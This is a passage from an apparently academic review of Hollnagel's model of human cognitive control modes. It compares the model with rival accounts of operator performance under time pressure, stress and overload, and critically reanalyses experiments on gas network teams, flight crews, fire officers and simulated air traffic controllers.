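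In this account, the level at which people work depends on how familiar the situation is. Trouble moves them up, towards slower and more conscious reasoning, whereas in Hollnagel's account it moves them down, towards scrambled control. The levels don't correspond to the control modes, since knowledge-based behaviour includes both careful analysis and trying things to see what happens. People can also work at more than one level at once, as when a pilot steers by skill while reasoning about a strange engine noise.

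Performance breaks down when people stay at the rule-based level after their rules have stopped working. At that level they read an instrument as a sign, which is a cue for a particular action. To reason about an unfamiliar fault, they have to read it as a symbol, which is evidence about what is happening inside the system. Rasmussen thinks this shift is difficult. He illustrates the difficulty with the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, where a stuck valve was letting water out of the reactor. One operator, Frederick, told Congress that he had taken a high water-level reading to mean there was too much water, because he was interpreting the gauge through the emergency procedure. Another, Faust, said the crew were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

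Following rules without understanding the fault worked much better at the Sequoyah plant in February 1981. An auxiliary operator misunderstood an instruction and opened valves that let reactor water spray into the containment building. According to Dougherty, the control room crew responded correctly, although it took 43 minutes to work out the cause. Their procedures covered a leak of this kind, so they didn't need to know why it had happened.

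Suppose one crew gets a familiar fault and a short deadline, while another gets an unfamiliar fault and an hour. Rasmussen's account predicts that the first crew will keep to its procedures and the second will have to abandon them. If time matters most, as Hollnagel argued, the first crew should be the one that abandons its procedures. Hollnagel could reply that an unfamiliar fault makes people feel short of time even when they have an hour. A fair test would therefore have to compare crews who feel equally rushed.

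Rasmussen also cites an experiment by Pew in which people tracked a regular wave. At somewhere between 0.5 and 1 cycle per second, they stopped correcting their errors and began to generate the pattern themselves. With less time per cycle, they relied more on anticipation, which they could do because the wave was predictable. A simple version of Hollnagel's account would lead us to expect the opposite. Tracking a wave by hand is very different from making decisions in a control room, but the result suggests that familiarity can make up for a shortage of time.

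### Tasks that compete for the same capacity

According to Wickens's theory of separate mental capacities, people do badly when their tasks together demand more of one capacity than they have, even if another capacity is barely in use.

Overload was a problem at Three Mile Island. Dougherty counts seven significant indications in the 28 seconds after the relief valve opened. Faust recalled, in Dougherty's paraphrase, that for the first ten minutes after the alarms sounded he didn't know whether he was alone in the control room.

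Suppose the gas operator has to watch two gauges at once. A designer could easily test Wickens's theory by replacing one gauge with a spoken reading. Her tasks and deadline would stay the same, but the theory predicts that she would do better because the tasks would interfere less with each other. Hollnagel's account predicts an improvement only if the change saves her time or makes her feel less rushed.

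It is hard to tell whether a person has reached a fixed limit or has chosen to work in a certain way. Howes, Lewis and Vera discuss this problem in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, using a classic laboratory task in which a person has to respond to two signals. Responses become slower as the gap between the signals shrinks. Some psychologists attribute this to a permanent mental bottleneck that lets people select only one response at a time. Meyer and Kieras argued that people might instead be deliberately holding back the second response.

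Howes and colleagues worked out when it makes sense to delay a response. If a person has to give responses in a set order, a longer gap between them wastes time but lowers the risk of giving them in the wrong order. The best gap depends on how much the person's reaction times vary, so someone with erratic timing should leave a longer one. They calculated the best strategy for each participant and compared the resulting predictions with data from four earlier experiments. The theory accounted quantitatively for individual participants' results as well as the averages. At least some of the delay that looks like overload may therefore be a margin people leave to avoid responding in the wrong order.

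Hollnagel's followers object to the whole idea of mental workload. Woltjer and colleagues present his models as an alternative, in which researchers treat the crew and their equipment as a single unit and study how it performs. The objection has merit because nobody can observe a capacity running out. If researchers infer overload only from poor performance, they can't use it to explain that performance. Wickens's theory avoids this problem when researchers use it to predict which tasks will interfere, as in the example with the spoken gauge.

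### Stress and narrowed attention

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused, and that they drop the peripheral ones first. Moderate arousal can therefore improve performance, since many peripheral cues are distractions. With more arousal, people miss relevant cues too. Someone in this state would look much like an operator in Hollnagel's opportunistic mode.

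If fear rather than lack of time narrows attention, a frightening explosion should narrow an operator's attention even if she knows she has an hour to respond. A calm crew that has practised a 30-second drill many times should keep its attention wide. An account based on how much time people feel they have predicts the reverse, unless the explosion also makes the operator feel rushed.

Dougherty describes another effect of stress, in which a crew clings to its early beliefs whatever the instruments later show. He considers this the major risk under stress, and suggests that people hold on to a finished plan because having one makes them less anxious. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) call this kind of failure "cognitive lockup" in *Behind Human Error*. The Three Mile Island crew cut back the emergency water supply four minutes into the accident and didn't block the leaking valve until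 two hours and 22 minutes had passed.

This behaviour is difficult to place among Hollnagel's modes. A crew that clings to one belief is too predictable to count as scrambled. We could call the crew opportunistic, because a single conspicuous reading dominated its decisions, or tactical, because it was following its training on the basis of a false construct. Both descriptions seem defensible, so it is hard to say what Hollnagel's model would have predicted.

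One difficulty for the stress account is that stress could be a result of losing control as well as a cause. Paries and Somvang (2017), in *Human capability to cope with unexpected events*, a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator, say that people continuously sense how much control they have and that the feeling of losing it sets off the stress response. Another difficulty is that a crew without any fear might not make better decisions. Paries and Somvang draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that emotion helps people decide under uncertainty. One of his patients, whose emotions were impaired, could drive on dangerous ice but compared the options endlessly and couldn't choose a date for his next appointment.

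### Simple strategies as a skill

A skilled person may also choose the hurried, narrow behaviour that the explanations so far have treated mainly as a sign that something has gone wrong. Paries and Somvang describe the French researcher René Amalberti's idea of a "cognitive trade-off", in which operators avoid effortful thinking as far as they can while still doing the job well enough. Most of the time they recognise a situation as typical and take the typical action. The best drivers use their skill to avoid difficult situations.

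An expert who acts on a conspicuous cue may therefore know what she is doing. The cue stands out to her because she has learned that it matters and that she can ignore the rest. Rasmussen likewise writes that acting from signs may be the normal way to work efficiently. An observer who doesn't know the job could easily mistake her skill for the opportunistic mode.

In March 1978 a technician at the Rancho Seco plant in California dropped a light bulb behind an instrument panel and caused a short circuit. The operators lost several of their main readings, including the water level in the steam generators. They started to cool the reactor by letting water out and pumping more in, guided by a water level that they could still read from the computer. Power to the instruments came back after 75 minutes, and half an hour later the plant was stable. Dougherty found no errors in the operators' response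 and, borrowing Hollnagel's term, called this kind of behaviour "opportunistic" but successful. He suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that the loss of information was so obvious that it made the crew drop their usual assumptions, and that a subtler loss might not have had this effect.

Choosing a cruder method can be right. In the gas example, with its invented figures, an operator with 45 seconds left can't finish the 90-second careful cycle, so her chance of success with it is zero. She has time for two hasty actions, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. She performs worse than she would have with more time, but no other choice open to her would have improved her performance.

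If people choose their strategies this way, their choice should depend on the stakes as well as the time available. If two groups of operators have the same deadline and feel equally rushed, but a wrong action would do ten times as much harm in the second group, that group should check more before acting. Hollnagel's account, at least in the form that rests on time and past outcomes, gives no reason to expect this difference. Choosing strategies this way should also lead a skilled operator to switch to a simple one as soon as she sees that time is short, without failing first.

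Skill and error are hard to separate because the same shortcut can produce either. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues start from the basic premise that the same factors govern both. For example, a habit of acting on the loudest alarm will help an operator on most days but cause problems when that alarm is misleading.

### Responses that fall behind a growing disturbance

Woods, Hollnagel's co-author, has also developed an account of how whole systems fail. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) lists three patterns of breakdown, of which decompensation is the closest to Hollnagel's loop. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, by Woods and Branlat, defines decompensation as a system using up its capacity to adapt while disturbances cascade. In the first phase, people or automatic controls compensate for a growing disturbance, so little seems to be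 wrong. In the second, they reach their limit and performance collapses.

Suppose the gas operator can send up to 10 units of surplus gas a minute to the storage holder (again, the figures are invented). The surplus is 1 unit in the first minute and grows by 1 unit every minute. For the first ten minutes she sends all of it to the holder, and the pressure doesn't change. She can't store 1 unit in the eleventh minute, 2 in the twelfth and 3 in the thirteenth, and by the end of the fourteenth minute 10 units have built up in the pipes.

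Every action she took in the first ten minutes worked, and the gauge stayed steady, so she had no reason to feel rushed. Woods's account therefore predicts some collapses without any earlier failure or drop in control mode. Hollnagel's loop can also produce a sudden collapse, for example when late feedback hides a mistake, but only if a mistake or a shortage of time starts it. The warning in the gas example is the fall in her spare capacity from 9 units a minute to zero, which she would notice only if she compared the flow with the holder's limit.

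Woods places part of the cause outside the control room. Experienced people anticipate bottlenecks and fill gaps in a system, and because they do it well, others in the organisation don't see that the system depends on this work. Managers under pressure to produce more may then cut the resources that made the work possible.

Paries and Somvang describe a similar process in the mind of one operator, whom they compare to a juggler keeping plates spinning. People who anticipate well know where to look, so they use less attention and have more time to anticipate. A surprise can reverse this: when one plate wobbles and needs a sudden effort, the other plates get less attention and begin to wobble too. This is very close to Hollnagel's loop, and it also includes time. But it starts with a surprise, so it could begin even when the person's last action succeeded and there was plenty of time left.

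### What would decide between them

Hollnagel can accept that unfamiliarity, overload and fear all play a part, since he treated time as one influence among several. The accounts conflict over which of these influences are necessary for performance to break down. The answer depends partly on what the control modes are.

If the modes are real states, an operator's behaviour should change in jumps. Researchers could test this by, for example, gradually shortening the deadline and counting how many sources of information operators consult before each action. Jumps should produce clusters of high and low counts with few in between, while a smooth decline would suggest that the modes are convenient labels for parts of a scale. Agreement between observers about which mode an operator is in wouldn't show that the modes are real states, because people can also agree on which days are "warm" and which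 are "hot" although temperature is continuous. Hollnagel's own description of control as a continuum favours the view that the modes are labels.

Airline researchers have had trouble finding outward signs of the modes. In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett wanted software that would adapt to the user's mode. Their earlier work had found no observable indicator that the software could use, although people could to some degree say which mode they were in, so they decided to let users switch the display themselves. Labels are enough for designing displays, because a hurried manager needs a simpler display whether or not she has entered a distinct mental state. But if "opportunistic" only means "somewhat less controlled", saying that a crew made mistakes because it had become opportunistic explains very little.

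Researchers also disagree about whether a shortage of time causes the drop in control or merely comes with it. A difficult fault can both take longer to solve and cause more errors, which would make time and errors related even if hurrying did no harm. Having more time doesn't guarantee better planning either. In the gas experiment, Stanton and colleagues expected one group of teams to have more capacity for planning because their display was simpler, but saw little sign that those teams used it.

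The Davis-Besse accident doesn't fit Hollnagel's account well. After the operator pressed the wrong buttons, the assistant shift supervisor noticed the mistake and tried to restart the auxiliary supply, which failed again. Despite the two failures and a shrinking margin, he then started a different, electrically driven pump in about five minutes, much faster than people who walked through the same job before and after the accident. Hollnagel's argument concerns what is likely, so one case can't refute it, and nobody recorded how much time the supervisor thought he had. But the case fits better with the idea that a skilled person under pressure picks a quicker method and puts in more effort.

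It is also unclear whether a lower mode is itself worse or only looks worse because people use it in worse situations. Patients in intensive care die more often than patients on other wards, but this doesn't mean that intensive care is harmful. Woltjer and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because the airline crews in each of their two experiments faced the same simulated events. They found that tactical and strategic control were associated with desirable performance. But more skilled crews may have both performed better and had more attention left for planning. The right comparison is between what a crew achieved and what it would have achieved in another mode, with the same fault and the same amount of time.

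Signal detection theory, which Howes and colleagues discuss as an early answer to a similar problem, suggests a way to test whether operators under pressure consider fewer goals by choice or because they have reached a limit. A person who misses faint sounds may have poor hearing or may be reluctant to report a sound without being sure. If the experimenter increases the reward for correct reports, the reluctant person will report more sounds, with more false alarms, but won't hear any better. Researchers could similarly raise the reward for careful work while keeping the deadline fixed. Operators who then consider more goals had been considering fewer by choice. Those who try to but can't have probably reached a limit.

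### The charge of circularity

Few critics have attacked the logic of Hollnagel's model in print, but some have doubted whether it can be tested. Grant (1997), in *Cognitive Architecture for Modelling Human Error in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, wrote that general work of the kind done by Rasmussen and Hollnagel is potentially very important but "difficult to test". Grant saw more promise in computer simulations of particular tasks, which researchers can compare with people doing similar work. Dougherty, who was sympathetic to Hollnagel, warned that once analysts had to produce numbers with so little data, contextual methods might turn out to be indistinguishable from older ones that adjust an estimate of reliability for influences such as stress and training.

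A more basic objection is that the model may be circular. Suppose an operator has only one goal, forgets about costs and doesn't check whether her last action worked. If this behaviour is our only evidence that she was in the scrambled mode, then the mode can't explain it. Stanton and colleagues quote Hollnagel as writing that the "essence of control is planning". If control is defined this way, people with more control plan more by definition, so their control can't explain why they plan more.

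The objection applies to time as well, because Hollnagel and Woods's table lists "inadequate" time as a feature of the scrambled mode. A researcher who uses the whole table to classify crews can't then count it as a discovery that scrambled crews are short of time. Similarly, an observer may well classify a crew as scrambled because it made three mistakes in a row, which would make it circular to find later that scrambled crews make the most mistakes.

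The best reply to the charge of circularity is that Hollnagel's account can be tested, because felt time and the outcome of the last action can both be measured without knowing the mode. Feigh and Pritchett already define the time allowed for solving a problem separately from the time the solution takes. Researchers could ask operators at fixed moments how long they think they have left, and check the plant's records to see whether each action worked. Other observers, who see neither the answers nor the records, could judge the mode only from how the operator chooses what to do. If people who feel short of time and have just failed don't move to a lower mode, Hollnagel is wrong.

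Asking operators how much time they have isn't quite enough, since panic itself may make an operator say she has none. Researchers could instead give every gas operator 180 seconds but show half of them a countdown that starts at 120. Because the task, the fault and the real deadline are the same for everyone, any difference between the groups would have to come from what they believe about time. Rasmussen's and Wickens's accounts give no direct reason to expect a difference, but the strategy account does, so the experiment would also have to vary the stakes to separate that account from Hollnagel's.

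In the worked example, this false belief raised the failure rate only from 1 percent to 5 percent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this difference would take roughly 300 operators in each group. Recording how operators choose each action would be more practical than waiting for them to fail, and would test Hollnagel's claim more directly.

If Hollnagel's defenders make this reply, they have to give up part of the table as an explanation. Crude evaluation becomes a sign of a low mode and can no longer be a cause of it. The number of goals can remain a cause only if it refers to the demands of the situation, which an experimenter can set in advance.

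## Experiments on whether people pass through the modes in order

In 2001 Stanton and colleagues published what they considered the first independent test of Hollnagel's model. They tested whether observers could reliably tell which mode a team was in, and whether teams moved through the modes in order, from strategic to tactical to opportunistic to scrambled and back. The teams almost always moved in order. But nearly any explanation of how people lose control would predict the same, so researchers need other evidence to show that failures and lost time cause the changes in mode.

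### The gas network experiment

The 96 participants, mostly students, worked in 24 teams of four. After an hour of training, each team ran the simulated gas network for about an hour. Customer demand could change at any time, and participants learned of a change only after it had happened.

Members of half the teams sat together, and members of the other half worked in separate places, linked by video and telephone. Within each half, six teams used a "virtual" display, a three-dimensional picture of the pipes, regulator and holder. The other six used an "abstract" display, which plotted six quantities, such as minimum pressure and closing stock, as the corners of a hexagon. A regular green hexagon marked the ideal result, and a red one showed the forecast for the end of the day, so a lopsided red shape meant that at least one quantity was forecast to miss its ideal value.

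One researcher watched the recordings and gave each minute a mode, with an extra category for minutes without interaction. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, chosen at random. The two sets of codes had a Spearman correlation of 0.793, where 1 means both researchers ranked the minutes in the same order. This is respectable, but it doesn't show how often they chose the same label. If one coded three minutes as strategic, tactical and opportunistic, and the other coded them as tactical, opportunistic and scrambled, the correlation would be 1 even though they disagreed about every minute.

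Teams that sat together spent more time in tactical control than separated teams with the abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than separated teams with the virtual display. Among the separated teams, those with the abstract display spent more time in opportunistic control than those with the virtual display. These differences were large. Each condition had six teams, so comparing two conditions gives 36 pairs of teams. For each result, the difference was in the direction described in at least 33.5 of the 36 pairs, counting a tie as half.

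The recordings suggest some reasons. Members of some separated teams said nothing to each other for the first several minutes and tended to act alone. The abstract display gave them only end-of-day forecasts, so a team that found a badly distorted hexagon after a couple of steps had to react. In teams that sat together, people quickly helped a colleague in difficulty. The best team sat together, used the abstract display, and planned and reviewed its work constantly.

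Separation may have left the teams with less time, since telephoning a colleague takes longer than turning round to ask. It also deprived them of help and a shared understanding of the task. The experiment can't isolate these effects, because Stanton and colleagues didn't vary how much time the teams had.

### Five skipped modes in 280 moves

The teams changed mode 280 times, or about 12 times each:

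| From | To strategic | To tactical | To opportunistic | To scrambled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | – | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Tactical | 5 | – | 87 | 3 | 95 |
| Opportunistic | 0 | 77 | – | 44 | 121 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 0 | 45 | – | 45 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 134 | 47 | 280 |

Only five moves skipped a mode, two from strategic to opportunistic and three from tactical to scrambled. Stanton and colleagues count all five against the model, although their introduction allows for some direct moves between tactical and scrambled control.

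Five is a small number only in comparison with what would happen if the order of the modes made no difference. In that case, a team leaving one mode would go to each of the others in proportion to how often teams entered them. For example, teams entered the three modes other than tactical 5 + 134 + 47 = 186 times, and 47 of these entries were into scrambled. So 47/186 of the 95 moves out of tactical, or 24, should have gone straight to scrambled. The same calculation for every mode gives:

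| Mode the team left | Moves | Share expected to skip a mode | Expected skips | Actual skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 19 | 181/275 | 12.5 | 2 |
| Tactical | 95 | 47/186 | 24.0 | 3 |
| Opportunistic | 121 | 5/146 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 45 | 99/233 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Total | 280 | | about 60 | 5 |

The teams clearly didn't jump between modes at random, but anything that changes little between readings will rarely skip a category. If someone reads an outdoor thermometer every minute and sorts the readings into cold, cool, warm and hot, they will hardly ever go from cold to warm without passing through cool. A team's fear, workload or understanding of the network probably changes gradually too, so each of the rival explanations predicts few skips. Hollnagel's description of control as a continuum predicts the same, even without his argument about failures and time.

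The coding may also have hidden some skips. If a team was tactical for half a minute and scrambled for the other half, the researcher had to choose one label, and opportunistic would have been a natural compromise.

The same recordings could provide a better test. Of the 121 moves out of the opportunistic mode, 44 (36 percent) went down to scrambled. If a team's control simply drifts up and down, a team that has just dropped from tactical to opportunistic is still close to the border and will usually go back up, so its chance of going on to scrambled should be below 36 percent. If each failure makes another more likely, as Hollnagel described, that chance should be above 36 percent. The totals don't record how a team entered the opportunistic mode, but the original minute-by-minute codes would.

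Stanton and colleagues say there was certainly no gradual deterioration over the hour, because teams often moved back up. By their figures, 127 of the 280 moves were upward. However, teams left the strategic mode 19 times and entered it only 5 times. A team can leave a mode more often than it enters it only if it started there. If these counts are right, at least 14 of the 24 teams started in the strategic mode and finished in a lower one, and the average team would have finished about 1.3 modes below where it started.

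The table leaves out moves to and from the "no interaction" category, so some teams may have gone straight from silence to strategic planning. Even if the decline was real, teams may just have planned most at the beginning, when they had little else to do.

Nobody checked whether an action had failed before each drop in control, or asked the teams how much time they thought they had. The experiment supports Hollnagel's description of the modes, but it didn't test his explanation of why people move between them.

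### Fire officers and flight crews

Lindbom and colleagues studied 22 experienced fire officers who were learning to work as a command staff, which supports the officer at the scene from a distant headquarters. The officers formed two groups of eleven. Each group spent about an hour on a simulated crash of a plane with 85 passengers, and later about two hours on an accident involving a truck with hazardous goods. The researchers assigned a mode to each five-minute period using four observations and nine questionnaire items.

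In the plane crash exercise, Group 1 was mostly in the opportunistic mode, with three five-minute periods in scrambled and one in tactical. Group 2 was tactical throughout. Both groups were mostly tactical in the truck exercise. Lindbom and colleagues report that control once dropped straight from tactical to scrambled, skipping opportunistic, but their scoring was so sensitive that a single drop like this is weak evidence that people skip modes.

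The classification could depend on a single coding decision, as one period from the plane crash shows. Between minutes 30 and 35, Group 1 scored 0.56 for scrambled, 0.45 for tactical and 0.42 for opportunistic, so the researchers classified it as scrambled. The observer had recorded that the group sought no information. If the observer had ticked "not observed" instead, the scrambled score would have been 0.31 and the group would have counted as tactical. Lindbom and colleagues admit that they had trouble telling "no information seeking" from "not observed", and no second observer checked the coding.

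The staff running the exercise also wanted the participants to feel stressed, so they put more pressure on a group that was doing well. In Hollnagel's account, success gives people more time, but in this exercise it led to more pressure. Group 2, which the instructors thought generally performed better, stayed in the tactical mode anyway. Skilled teams may be able to stay in the same mode under extra pressure, but nobody measured how much more pressure Group 2 faced.

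Woltjer and colleagues describe their two flight simulator experiments in *Safety Science*, volume 199. In the first, 12 airline crews flew a simulated Boeing 747. Strong wind forced them to abandon the landing, the autopilot stopped following the heading they set, and a bird strike then knocked out one engine and damaged two others. Industry experts, who had listed the actions a good crew should take, scored the crews. The researchers picked nine crews with scores near the top or bottom, and assigned each a mode for managing the engines and another for the second approach.

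In managing the engines, the three crews that were tactical or better carried out an average of 62 percent of the listed actions, compared with 34 percent for the other six. Leaving out the crews with middling scores probably made this relation look stronger than it was.

The experiment can't show whether a shortage of time lowered the crews' control, because the researchers judged each crew's mode partly by how much time it seemed to have. Their notes show that crews partly determined how much time they had. Crew 10 deliberately made time to run procedures and assess risks, and carried out 75 percent of the listed actions on the second approach. Crew 12 had just enough time for the engines until it turned early towards the runway, after which it had too little. It carried out 14 percent of the actions for the engines and 13 percent for the approach.

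Crew 12 illustrates how a poor decision can use up time, as Hollnagel argued. But it also shows why a correlation between time and mode is hard to interpret, since a shortage of time may be either a cause or a result of bad planning.

Crew 11 managed the engines opportunistically, scoring 29 percent, but handled the second approach tactically and then strategically, scoring 75 percent. The two activities largely overlapped in time. If a crew can be in two modes at once, a single sequence of modes, like the one Stanton and colleagues recorded for each team, leaves out part of what people are doing.

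In the second experiment, ten crews took off from Amsterdam in a simulated Airbus A330 and had to deal with overheating engine oil, a lightning strike and an approaching storm. Woltjer and colleagues analysed the crews' layers of activity, such as setting goals and carrying out tasks, instead of their control modes. Some low-scoring crews got stuck on immediate problems and discussed where to land only when they were already near Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them again. This is some evidence that people who plan narrowly create further problems for themselves. The scores are weaker evidence, because crews lost a point just for landing at Amsterdam.

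### Studies that made the task harder or shorter

Changing one condition and seeing whether the mode changes is a stronger way to find out what lowers control. In *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload* (2020), Rauffet, Said and colleagues asked 20 students to keep two simulated aircraft fuel tanks at about 2,500 units by switching pumps. Each student did three runs, each with three easier minutes followed by four minutes with a long pump breakdown.

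Rauffet and colleagues compared the modes in the easier and harder parts of 56 runs. Runs in scrambled mode rose from 4 to 15, while runs in tactical mode fell from 26 to 3. They concluded that people seem to move through the modes in order, as in the gas experiment. Yet 9 of the 30 changes skipped a mode, including three that went all the way from strategic to scrambled. If order had made no difference, the calculation used for the gas teams gives about 14 expected skips. This result is much weaker evidence of order than the gas teams' 5 skips against an expected 60. The skips aren't good evidence against order either, since the students could have passed through other modes during the minutes covered by a single reading.

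A bigger problem is that Rauffet and colleagues inferred the mode from the fuel levels. Students who kept both tanks within limits counted as tactical, or as strategic if they also kept a large reserve. Students who let a tank go far outside the limits counted as scrambled. A broken pump drains the tanks, so it could lower a student's "mode" without changing how the student chose actions. The study also can't show whether failure leads to a lower mode, because the researchers defined the lower modes partly by failure.

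Sensors on the students' foreheads recorded blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which tends to rise with mental effort. At most of the sensors, blood oxygen was lower in the tactical mode than in any other. If the measure is reliable, students who had lost control of the tanks were working harder than those in the tactical mode. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people in lower modes think less, although the students may have made the extra effort only after they saw the tanks going wrong.

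In *Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026), Kim, Stanslaski and Dorneich had 37 participants play an air traffic control game at four levels of difficulty in three sessions, and did not define the mode by success or failure. Participants answered questions about their behaviour and how much spare mental capacity they felt they had. They felt they had less at harder levels, and they planned less when they felt this way. With experience, they felt they had more spare capacity and planned more. A statistical analysis indicated that difficulty affected the mode by changing how much spare capacity participants felt they had.

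These results support Hollnagel's general view that people's sense of their situation influences how they choose actions. But Kim and colleagues measured how much spare capacity players felt they had, whereas Hollnagel's argument depends on how much time people feel they have, so the study fits Wickens's theory at least as well. They also varied only the difficulty and the amount of experience, so a player who had just done badly might have reported both little spare capacity and little planning without one having caused the other.

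Kim and colleagues also found that planning was associated with better performance on complex tasks when players felt they had capacity to spare. When they planned despite feeling short of capacity, their performance declined. This supports Hollnagel and Woods's later view that the best mode depends on the circumstances.

Among these studies, only the airline experiment by Feigh and colleagues varied the time limit. It followed the fieldwork that Feigh and Pritchett describe on airline managers' quiet and busy days. Busy days bring more problems as well as less time, so fieldwork can't separate their effects.

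In the experiment, 16 undergraduates rescheduled the flights of a four-aircraft airline after disruptions such as bad weather. They had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes, in a balanced order, and afterwards rated their own mode from 1 to 10. They gave lower ratings with 3 minutes than with 13 or 18. Neither the ratings nor how rushed the participants felt differed reliably among the three longer limits. Hollnagel's emphasis on felt time would explain this, because an extra ten minutes shouldn't change the mode of someone who doesn't feel rushed.

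Participants could also ask for extra information, which took time to arrive, and they used more of it when they had more time. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on their own ratings, but it may only mean that people can't collect such information in three minutes, however they choose their actions.

The self-ratings are also less reliable because the researchers had explained Hollnagel's four modes to the participants beforehand. Participants who had just been given three minutes to reschedule an airline could easily guess which end of the scale to choose. Those who were frustrated or thought they had done badly also rated their mode lower, perhaps because they judged their control by the result. Ratings of mental demand and effort didn't predict the mode, which is some evidence against overload as the explanation.

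A lower mode wasn't always the worse choice. Some of the poorest solutions came from participants who had only three minutes and said they had been tactical. Feigh and colleagues suggest that these participants tried to do more than the time allowed.

In the last run, the researchers interrupted the participants after two minutes with news that an aircraft was diverting because of a bomb threat. Ten of the 16 said they had changed mode, some moving up and others down. The average mode showed no reliable change in a direct comparison, though the interruption did help predict the mode in an analysis that also included the time limit and the use of extra information. The participants hadn't caused the interruption, so it didn't test what happens after a person's own action fails.

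A 2004 experiment by Jobidon, Rousseau and Breton also linked time pressure in a changing task to lower control modes and poorer performance, according to Feigh and colleagues. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a severe shortage of time affects how people choose actions. There is much less evidence that people's own failures cause the shortage, or that the resulting change of mode makes them fail again.

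### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test the whole loop, researchers would have to make some actions fail at random. Counting ordinary failures isn't enough, because some people fail more often than others. Suppose half of the operators fail 10 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent, whether or not their previous action failed. Overall, 30 percent of actions fail, but an action that follows a failure fails 43 percent of the time, because the earlier failure probably came from one of the operators who fail more often. Failures would appear to cause more failures even though no operator's performance had changed.

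The gas simulator could avoid this problem. Suppose an operator gets two alarms, one after the other. She responds correctly to the first, and the valve is randomly set to work or stick. In either case, a colleague takes over the first alarm, leaving her with only the second. She is randomly given 180 or 120 seconds to deal with it, shown on a countdown. Observers who don't know what happened earlier record how many gauges she consults, whether she considers the other areas, and whether she checks the result.

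| First action | Time for the second alarm | Her control if only lost time matters | Her control if only distress at failing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 180 seconds | Normal | Normal |
| Works | 120 seconds | Lower | Normal |
| Fails | 180 seconds | Normal | Lower |
| Fails | 120 seconds | Lower | Lower |

The most useful group would be the operators whose first action fails but who still get 180 seconds. If they work as carefully as the operators whose action succeeded, then failure lowers control only when it uses up time, as Hollnagel's loop requires. If their control drops, then failure can lower control without using up time. That result would fit the stress account, but it could fit Hollnagel's wider model equally well, because that model includes the outcome of the last action as a separate influence on control.

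To test other explanations, the researchers could train half of the operators to expect sticking valves. If control drops because the failure is unfamiliar, it should drop only among the untrained operators. The researchers could also make the consequences of a wrong action more serious for half of the operators, to see whether people choose their strategies deliberately.

The researchers would also need to show that a lower mode makes people fail. They could give everyone 180 seconds but require half the operators to look at the other areas' gauges before acting, and hide those gauges from the rest. If both groups succeed equally often, narrow attention does no harm in this task, and the loop can't continue. The gauges should respond slowly and mistakes should have consequences, so operators can't rely on trial and error.

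Finally, the researchers could test whether failures build on each other. One group of operators would handle 20 alarms in a row, and any time they lost on one alarm would come off the next. Each operator in a second group would get the same 20 time limits as a partner in the first group, but in shuffled order, so that her own failures didn't affect how much time she got. Both groups would include weaker and stronger operators. If failures cluster more in the first group, time lost on one alarm is contributing to failures on later ones, whereas equal clustering in both groups would mean that Hollnagel's loop isn't the reason for it.

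The two-alarm experiment would need about 64 operators in each of its four groups, or 256 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate difference (half a standard deviation) in how many gauges they consult. Stanton and colleagues recruited 96 people. Testing each operator several times would reduce the number needed, but operators who see valves stick repeatedly may start to suspect the simulator. Researchers also can't put anyone in real danger in a laboratory, so the experiment would test the effects of lost time better than those of fear.

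## The account as a computer model of air traffic controllers

Hollnagel argued that failed actions and a shortage of time lower control, but a computer model must specify how many failures, or how little time, it takes. Blom and colleagues at the National Aerospace Laboratory in Amsterdam set these thresholds for air traffic controllers. They wanted to estimate the risk of accidents, not to test Hollnagel's model.

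The laboratory's software, TOPAZ (Traffic Organization and Perturbation AnalyZer), simulates aircraft, radar, radios and people, and estimates how often aircraft would collide. In an earlier study, the simulated controller did nothing until an automatic alert warned that two aircraft were getting too close. Operational experts objected that this was too pessimistic, because real controllers watch the radar and anticipate trouble. The team therefore needed a simulated controller who watches the radar between other tasks and whose performance varies over time.

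### Turning time and failure into counts

Blom and colleagues first divided the job into 19 subtasks. This required 342 rules about which subtask could interrupt which, and another 171 about which ones the controller could do at the same time. They then grouped the subtasks into six tasks that the controller does one at a time, in a fixed order of priority:

1. responding to an automatic alert
2. correcting an aircraft seen to be well off course
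3. giving ordinary clearances, which are instructions to pilots
4. coordinating with other controllers
5. other conversation with pilots
6. watching the radar

The controller is always in either the tactical or the opportunistic mode, depending on two counts. The number of tasks waiting represents subjectively available time, and the number of corrective actions in the last two minutes (tasks 1 and 2 on the list) represents the outcome of previous actions. If either count is too high, the controller switches to the opportunistic mode.

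Both counts are easy to compute, but they leave out part of what Hollnagel meant. Three routine calls that can wait ten minutes count for more than one conflict that needs an answer in 30 seconds. The simulated controller also can't misjudge how much time it has, because its "subjective" time is the true length of the queue. A real controller might feel calm with four tasks waiting or rushed with one.

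The count of corrective actions can go up even when the controller does her job well, for example when a navigation system fails and she quickly sends the aircraft back to its route. If she doesn't notice the aircraft at all, the count stays at zero. In the more detailed version of the model, Blom and colleagues counted how often the controller had to follow up an instruction that hadn't worked well enough, which is closer to Hollnagel's idea of a failed action.

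### What the mode changes

In the detailed version, a tactical controller divides the radar display into regions and checks them in order. After an interruption, she resumes at the region she was checking. She replans routes with safety and efficiency in mind. An opportunistic controller looks around the display at random, so her picture of the traffic may be incomplete or wrong. She looks only a short way ahead and solves only the immediate problem.

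Pilots repeat each instruction back so that the controller can catch mistakes. A tactical controller checks this read-back and later checks that the aircraft is doing what she asked, but an opportunistic one may skip either check. In the simpler six-task version, the opportunistic controller also does the general tasks (3 to 5 on the list) faster but with more errors. She may give the wrong instruction, such as mixing up a heading and a speed, or give the right instruction to the wrong aircraft.

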